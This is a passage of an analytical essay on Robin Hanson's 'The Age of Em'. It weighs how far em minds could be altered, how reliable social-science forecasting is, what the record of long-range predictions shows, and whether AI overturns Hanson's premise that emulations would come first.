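Higher wages would protect unaltered ems for a while. Let m be the margin between an em's wage and its running cost, and s the share of the cost that a tweak saves. If competition keeps wages at the same margin above the cheapest ems' costs, an unaltered em can still pay its way when

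(1 + m) × (1 − s) ≥ 1

If a tweak saves 10 percent, m has to be at least 11 percent. The table shows how many such tweaks could spread, one after another, before an em with none of them could no longer afford to run.

| Wage above running cost | Tweaks an unaltered em could survive |
|---|---|
| 1% | 0 |
| 10% | 0 |
| 50% | 3 |
| 300%, the top of Hanson's range | 13 |

Even the best clan at a job could lose its work by refusing a tweak that the second-best clan accepted, if Hanson is right that the best is only about 3 percent more productive.

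However, the tweak has to be nearly harmless to the em's work. If it also lowered output by 10 percent, the saving would disappear. Hanson's respect for the usefulness of human habits matters most here. Employers would keep an em's sense of humor if losing it drove customers away, but they would remove its love of music if nobody at work could tell the difference. The tweak might also work in only one clan's brains, and then each clan would have to pay for its own research.

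The first savings would probably come from cheaper emulation software. In a passage quoted in Overcoming Bias' *Brain Emulation and Hard Takeoff*, Hanson expects engineers to cut corners while checking that the em "stayed sane". He thinks they would easily cut costs by "several orders of magnitude" before further savings became hard to find. Many shortcuts would have no effect on the em's mind. But sanity is a low standard, and ems could accidentally lose subtle traits that nobody tested for.

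### Findings that would show the limits hold

Researchers could start with emulated animals, for example by trying to run a simulated mouse on much less computing power without changing how it behaves alone. If they succeeded but the mouse then failed to get along with other mice, that would support Hanson's view that social abilities depend on much of the brain. Researchers could also test stimulants on outstanding professionals over whole projects and ask colleagues to judge the results. Hanson's case would be stronger if the drugs helped with routine work but made the best people worse at their jobs.

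Tests on ems could measure how much the parts of the brain depend on one another. If two tweaks each raise output by 5 percent and affect separate parts of the mind, together they should raise it by about 10 percent. If pairs of tweaks usually gave much less than that, or did harm, researchers would soon run out of useful combinations. An employer could also follow tweaked and unaltered copies of the same em through a hundred-year career, which would take about five weeks at typical em speeds. Hanson would be right about the limits on altering em minds if the unaltered copies, or copies with only a few tweaks, were still winning contracts at the end.

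## Whether social science can forecast the psychology of future minds

Nobody has made an em, so every forecast about em minds relies on research on people, who couldn't be copied. Hanson thinks this research is enough for useful guesses. In Info-Tech Research Group's interview *Robin Hanson*, from about ten years after *The Age of Em* came out, he says he has heard all his life that nobody can say much about the future, so he "crammed this book full of detail" to show how much one could say.

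### Hanson's method

Hanson starts with one new technology, cheap brain emulation, and works out its effects from what researchers already believe. According to the book's *Introduction*, he begins with physics and engineering, moves to economics, and finishes with sociology and psychology. He tries not to be "creative or contrarian" and wants a simple baseline that others can vary. He calls his conclusions "educated and often weak guesses".

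Hanson takes a field's standard results, draws the easy conclusions and moves on when the work gets hard. In his talk on the book, he compares this to looking for lost keys under a lamppost. He skips the transition to an em world because people who don't know where they are going are harder to predict.

This approach lets the book cover many topics, but it covers best the ones researchers happen to have studied. Hanson can say how often an em would need a break because psychologists have measured mental fatigue. He has much less evidence about how it would feel to meet a copy of oneself.

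Hanson uses long-run history as a rough check. The human economy doubled about every 250,000 years among foragers, every 1,000 years among farmers and every 15 years in the industrial era. Farming therefore sped up growth about 250 times, and industry about 67 times. Another speedup in that range would cut the doubling time to between three and twelve weeks. Communities have also grown, from forager bands of 20 to 50 people to farming villages of 500 to 2,000 and modern cities of 100,000 to 10 million. Each size is roughly the square of the one before, which suggests em communities of about a trillion. Hanson calls these predictions "fantastic" and notes that they depend on very few data points. We also can't infer from them what the members of such a community would think or feel.

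### How confident Hanson is

In a passage Alexander quotes in *Book Review*, Hanson expects his analysis to usefully inform at least 30 percent of future situations if his main assumptions hold, and at least 10 percent whether or not they hold. Fitch notes that Hanson puts the odds of a completely accurate forecast below one in a thousand. This is a small concession, because a book that made 31 independent forecasts, each with an 80 percent chance of being right, would have only about a one in a thousand chance of getting them all right.

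The 30 and 10 percent figures suggest how likely Hanson thought his assumptions were. If P is the chance that they hold, and u is the share of situations his analysis would still inform if they failed, then

0.3 × P + u × (1 − P) = 0.1

Hanson expects his analysis to usefully inform at least 30 percent of future situations if his key assumptions hold, and at least 10 percent overall. Treating these minimums as exact gives a rough estimate of how likely he thinks the assumptions are. The estimate is one third if the analysis would be useless without them, and one fifth if it would still inform 5 percent of situations.

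It is hard to check whether an analysis has "usefully informed" anyone. Even under a stricter standard, the result depends heavily on the scoring method. Hanson and Caplan's scores for the same five pages ranged from 31 to 80 percent wrong. Hanson also asked how his accuracy would compare with that of tenured social scientists attempting the same task. Caplan, on Econlib (2016), put him at the 20th percentile, because no standard theory predicts whom employers would copy.

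A 30 percent success rate would be impressive for a book this detailed, but readers would still not know which 30 percent to believe. Some of Hanson's forecasts depend on much weaker assumptions than others.

### What competition can settle

Hanson usually describes a competitive equilibrium, the state a market reaches once no worker, firm or clan can gain by acting differently. By reasoning about this equilibrium alone, he predicts that wages would fall close to the cost of training and running an em, and that employers would copy the best workers. These are his safest forecasts, and they hold regardless of what ems believe or feel, as long as copying is cheap and legal and some capable ems will accept the wage.

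Competition has no such effect on traits that make no difference to output. If two clans work equally well, and one starts the day with a prayer and the other with a song of the same length, employers have no reason to prefer either. The em world could end up with any mixture of the two.

Some customs also persist just because everyone else follows them. Drivers want to use the same side of the road as other drivers, so either side works, and which one they use depends on history. Em offices might settle into formal manners or constant teasing in the same way. Game theorists have proved that when people deal with each other repeatedly, as ems with century-long careers would, and care enough about the future, many patterns can be stable, including generous cooperation and permanent suspicion. This counts against the interviewer's suggestion to Hanson, on The Not Unreasonable Podcast, that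 game theory could supply "immutable laws" for this kind of speculation.

Feelings are even harder to predict, because an employer who looks only at output may copy compulsive workers as readily as enthusiastic ones. Hanson therefore also has to use findings about human psychology to predict em happiness, religion or loyalty, and these findings may not apply in the em world.

### Correlations that depend on their surroundings

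In 1976 the economist Robert Lucas argued that a reliable correlation can fail once a government bases policy on it, because people change their behavior when policy changes. Many economists had believed that governments could reduce unemployment by accepting higher inflation, because the two had often moved in opposite directions. But when inflation rose in the 1970s, workers and firms came to expect it and built it into their wages and prices, and unemployment rose too.

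Emulation would change conditions far more than any inflation policy. Hanson's forecast that more ems would be married shows the difficulty because it depends on a link between marriage and productivity. Kate Antonovics and Robert Town (2004) compared identical twin brothers and estimated that marriage raised men's wages by as much as 27 percent. One common explanation is that wives take over housework, which leaves husbands more time and energy for their jobs. Ems in virtual reality would have no housework, so if this explanation is correct, employers would have less reason to favor married ems. If marriage instead makes people steadier, the link might still hold.

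Lucas recommended building forecasts on things that stay the same when policy changes, such as people's tastes and the available technology. This helps Hanson, because an em's brain would work like its original's. His forecasts about work breaks should be more reliable than his forecasts about marriage, because how fast attention fades during a task probably depends mainly on the brain. The effects of marriage, age or churchgoing on a career depend much more on bodies, households, employers and laws.

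Some forecasts go beyond anything researchers have observed. Humans are most productive at around age 40 to 50, but Hanson expects ems to peak somewhere between 50 years and a few centuries of experience, a range that extends well past any human career. He reasons partly from software, which becomes harder to modify as programmers adapt it to particular uses, and partly from people, who learn fewer new skills as they age. These comparisons suggest that em careers would end but give little idea of when.

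The original findings may also be wrong. In 2015 the Open Science Collaboration reported repeating 100 psychology studies and getting a statistically significant result in only 36 percent. Colin Camerer and colleagues (2016) repeated 18 laboratory experiments in economics, and 11 replicated. Hanson relies on findings that he considers well established, which should be safer than a typical single study. Still, his forecasts about em personality depend heavily on psychology, so errors in that research would affect them more than his forecasts about wages, which need little of it.

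### Do efficient institutions win?

Alexander thinks Hanson too readily assumes that competition would lead ems to the best institutions. For example, Hanson expects ems to make decisions using prediction markets, where people bet on what will happen and the prices serve as forecasts. Hanson has promoted these markets for decades with mixed success. Alexander compares him to John Watkins, an engineer who predicted in 1900 that English would drop the letters C, X and Q as inefficient.

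Hanson himself worked from 1984 to 1993 on Xanadu, an early project to link documents by computer. He points out that its members foresaw many important features of the World Wide Web. But Xanadu also planned two-way links and automatic payments to authors. The Web had neither, and it won because it was simpler and easier to adopt. Xanadu's members correctly predicted what people would want to do but not which design they would use.

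Businesses can also fail to adopt better methods for a long time. Nicholas Bloom and colleagues (2013) gave free management advice to randomly chosen textile plants in India, and productivity rose by 17 percent in the first year. Many of the recommended practices had been standard elsewhere for decades. The owners either had not heard of them or doubted they would help.

Em firms might learn faster, since an employer could copy an entire well-run team. Firms with thin profits would also go bankrupt sooner if they were badly managed. But the em era might be too short for better firms to take over just by growing. Suppose a better practice begins in 1 percent of the economy, and each time the economy doubles, the firms that use it grow by a fraction s more than their rivals. After n doublings,

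users' share ÷ everyone else's share = (1 ÷ 99) × (1 + s)ⁿ

For the practice to reach half the economy, s would have to be about 47 percent if the era lasted a year, with 12 monthly doublings, or 21 percent if it lasted two years. Few management practices give such a large advantage, so most would have to spread by imitation. Typical ems would experience the era as one or two thousand years, which is plenty of time to notice what works, though managers protecting their careers might still resist it.

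Hanson has stronger support for his prediction that old institutions will survive. He told Info-Tech Research Group that language, law, trade and money are lasting innovations, like tools that no later society would want to give up. These have worked in many very different societies, whereas no society has yet run itself with prediction markets.

### Long chains of inference

Even good guesses become unreliable when a forecast needs several of them at once. Hanson's prediction that poverty would make ems more deferential and traditional needs at least five things to be true:

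- Wealth weakened these values in the past.
- Losing wealth would bring them back.
- Low pay would have this effect even on ems who were comfortable and safe.
- Ems copied from adults would still change their values.
- The values that returned would include the ones Hanson lists.

If each of the five steps has an 80 percent chance of being true, and the steps are independent, the whole argument has a 0.8⁵, or about 33 percent, chance of being sound. The table shows how quickly this chance falls as steps are added.

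| Chance that each step is right | 3 steps | 5 steps | 10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 86% | 77% | 60% |
| 80% | 51% | 33% | 11% |
| 60% | 22% | 8% | under 1% |

However, a forecast can be right even if the argument for it is wrong. If the argument about deference fails and nothing else is known, ems are about equally likely to be more or less deferential than humans. The forecast therefore has a 33 percent chance of being right for Hanson's reasons and another 33 percent chance of being right by luck. A precise forecast, such as one of the typical speed of an em, is much less likely to be right by luck.

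Multiplying the probabilities of the steps may also be too pessimistic, because the steps are not really independent. Someone convinced that wealth weakened these values will find it easier to believe that poverty would restore them.

Hanson tries to keep his chains of inference short, but nearly all his forecasts depend on cheap copying, weak regulation and minds that engineers cannot redesign. An error in any of these assumptions, or about whom employers would choose, would make many forecasts wrong at once. The book is therefore more likely to be mostly right or mostly wrong than a reader might expect from its separate sections.

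### The record of long-range forecasts

Hanson defends long-range forecasting with several examples, which Alexander quotes. Charbonneau and colleagues (2013) scored about a thousand technology forecasts and found them better than chance even 10 to 25 years ahead. *The Year 2000*, a 1967 book by Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener, predicted population correctly. Hanson, citing Albright (2002), also says the book was 80 percent correct about computers and communications and 50 percent correct about other technology.

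Alexander replies that these forecasts looked only about 10 to 30 years ahead and were mostly simple numerical estimates. The only example comparable to Hanson's book is Watkins's 1900 article, which described life a century later. Hanson thinks Watkins did well, but Alexander, scoring generously, judges only 8 of his 28 predictions even somewhat correct. For example, he gives Watkins credit for predicting that Americans would grow two inches taller, although the same sentence predicted a life expectancy of only fifty. Watkins also expected strawberries as large as apples, the extermination of insects and the end of street-level traffic in cities. His correct predictions were mostly of technologies slightly beyond those of his own time.

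A 1930 essay by John Maynard Keynes is a closer parallel to Hanson's attempt to predict attitudes from economics. Keynes predicted that within a century living standards in advanced countries would be four to eight times higher, and that people would then need to work only about fifteen hours a week. Incomes in Britain and the United States have already risen by about that much, but Keynes was wrong about what people would do with the growth, since most full-time employees still work more than twice those hours.

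More recent studies have had mixed results. In 2022 the research firm Arb scored old predictions by three science-fiction writers. Of the predictions it could clearly judge, Isaac Asimov and Arthur C. Clarke got a little under half right, and Robert Heinlein about a third. Philip Tetlock and colleagues (2023) examined political forecasts that experts had made up to 25 years ahead. Specialists did better than other experts at predicting which countries would acquire nuclear weapons, but not at predicting changes to national borders.

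Detailed stories about the future can also be accurate, at least over short periods. In August 2021, before ChatGPT existed, the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo described year by year how AI might develop until 2026. Collier (2026), in *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*, calls the forecast "frighteningly accurate". But people are more likely to look back at a forecast that came true, and Kokotajlo was predicting five years of change in a technology that already existed.

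None of these studies tests whether social scientists can predict attitudes in a society transformed by a new technology. Historians could test this with obscure societies that had adopted, say, irrigation or firearms. They would describe each society before the change, conceal its name, and ask economists and psychologists to predict its religion, family life and work habits a century later. If the experts did no better than a guess that nothing would change, Hanson's method would look weak for the forecasts that interest most readers.

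### The premise that ems would come first

Hanson has already had one large forecast tested. He expected ems to arrive before other software could match human workers. In his talk, he explains that he asked AI researchers with at least twenty years in the field how far it had come in that time towards human-level ability. They typically answered 5 to 10 percent, with no sign of acceleration. At that rate,

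time needed = 20 years ÷ 0.05 to 0.10 = 200 to 400 years

The calculation assumes that researchers can judge the whole distance to human-level AI and that progress will continue at the same pace. Hanson had a personal reason to doubt more exciting forecasts. In 1983 he was so impressed by demonstrations that he left graduate school for Silicon Valley, where he did AI research for nine years and found that human-level AI was not close.

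He told this story in *When will computers be smarter than humans?*, written when the language model GPT-3 was in the news. His median date for human-level AI was then about 2150, and he was "pretty sure" it would not come within thirty years. He thought ems were a bit more likely to arrive first than AI built on language models. An outline of his appearance on The Cognitive Revolution, a podcast, gives a range of 60 to 90 years.

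Forecasters now argue about which year advanced AI will arrive. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that Kokotajlo's median date for AI that could replace all of a leading AI company's human programmers moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. Even people who follow the field closely have been too cautious. Planned Obsolescence's *Revisiting a prediction ten months early* (2026) describes how a researcher published forecasts of AI's programming ability in January 2026 and found a month later that they were "much too conservative". AI agents now often complete programming work that would take a skilled engineer a day or longer.

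Brain emulation is much further from practical use. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation 2025*, estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly towards it. According to the report, nobody has recorded the activity of every neuron in any animal's brain. Faithful emulations of animals with fewer than a million neurons, such as fruit flies, might be possible within a decade for a few hundred million dollars or less. A human brain has about a million times as many neurons as a fly's. Asimov Press expects the first models of fly or fish larva brains within years, but says that mouse and human brains would require an enormous investment.

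Hanson's guess that ems would arrive within about a century still looks reasonable. His mistake was expecting them before human-level AI. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* puts the first human emulation in the mid-2040s at the earliest and finds almost no overlap between that timeline and current forecasts for human-level AI. Ems could still come first if AI progress stalled for decades, but there is little sign of that.

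Hanson has also become less sure that ems will arrive before other kinds of AI, though he still gives talks about the book, including one that the Foresight Institute recorded in 2026. He told Info-Tech Research Group that ems are "not obviously the first kind of AI" people will build, but that there is still "a substantial chance". He added that a scenario with a 1 percent chance deserves a book, and that this one is at least that likely. He also fears that the em era will come later than he had hoped, mainly because he expects today's civilization to decline first. If the chance of ems coming first were only 1 percent, and the analysis were useless otherwise, the book would inform about 0.3 percent of future situations, far below Hanson's original 10 percent.

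### What the mistaken premise changes

AI coming first cannot disprove a forecast about what ems would do *if* they came first. Hanson makes a similar distinction in *Alexander on Age of Em*, where he claims expertise on what would happen if cheap ems were the next great change, but less on how likely that is. His AI forecast relied on researchers' impressions of their own progress, whereas his forecasts about em workers rely on economics and studies of human beings, so an error in one is only weak evidence of an error in the other. His error about AI does show that he can be too confident when he expects the future to continue a past trend, which is a reason for caution about the growth patterns he finds in history.

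AI partly tests Hanson's economics, because a company can copy a trained model as easily as his employers could copy an em. A small number of models now do a large share of AI work, much as Hanson expects a few clans to dominate em labor. This supports his claim that copying concentrates work among the best performers. It provides very little evidence about whether ems would be religious or loyal, since no language model is a copy of a particular person's brain.

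If capable AI is already available when ems arrive, the forecasts about em workers will need new assumptions. An employer would not pay an em more than the price of software that did the job equally well. If that price were below the cost of running an em, the em would have no job, however little pay it would accept. Since the first human emulations would be very expensive to run, competition from software could rule out most em labor for years.

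Ems might still find work where customers wanted a human mind, for example as companions, witnesses to their originals' lives or judges of what people value. Employers would then choose them for warmth, honesty or resemblance to someone a customer loved, so the habits of today's most productive lawyers and engineers would tell us little about those ems' personalities.
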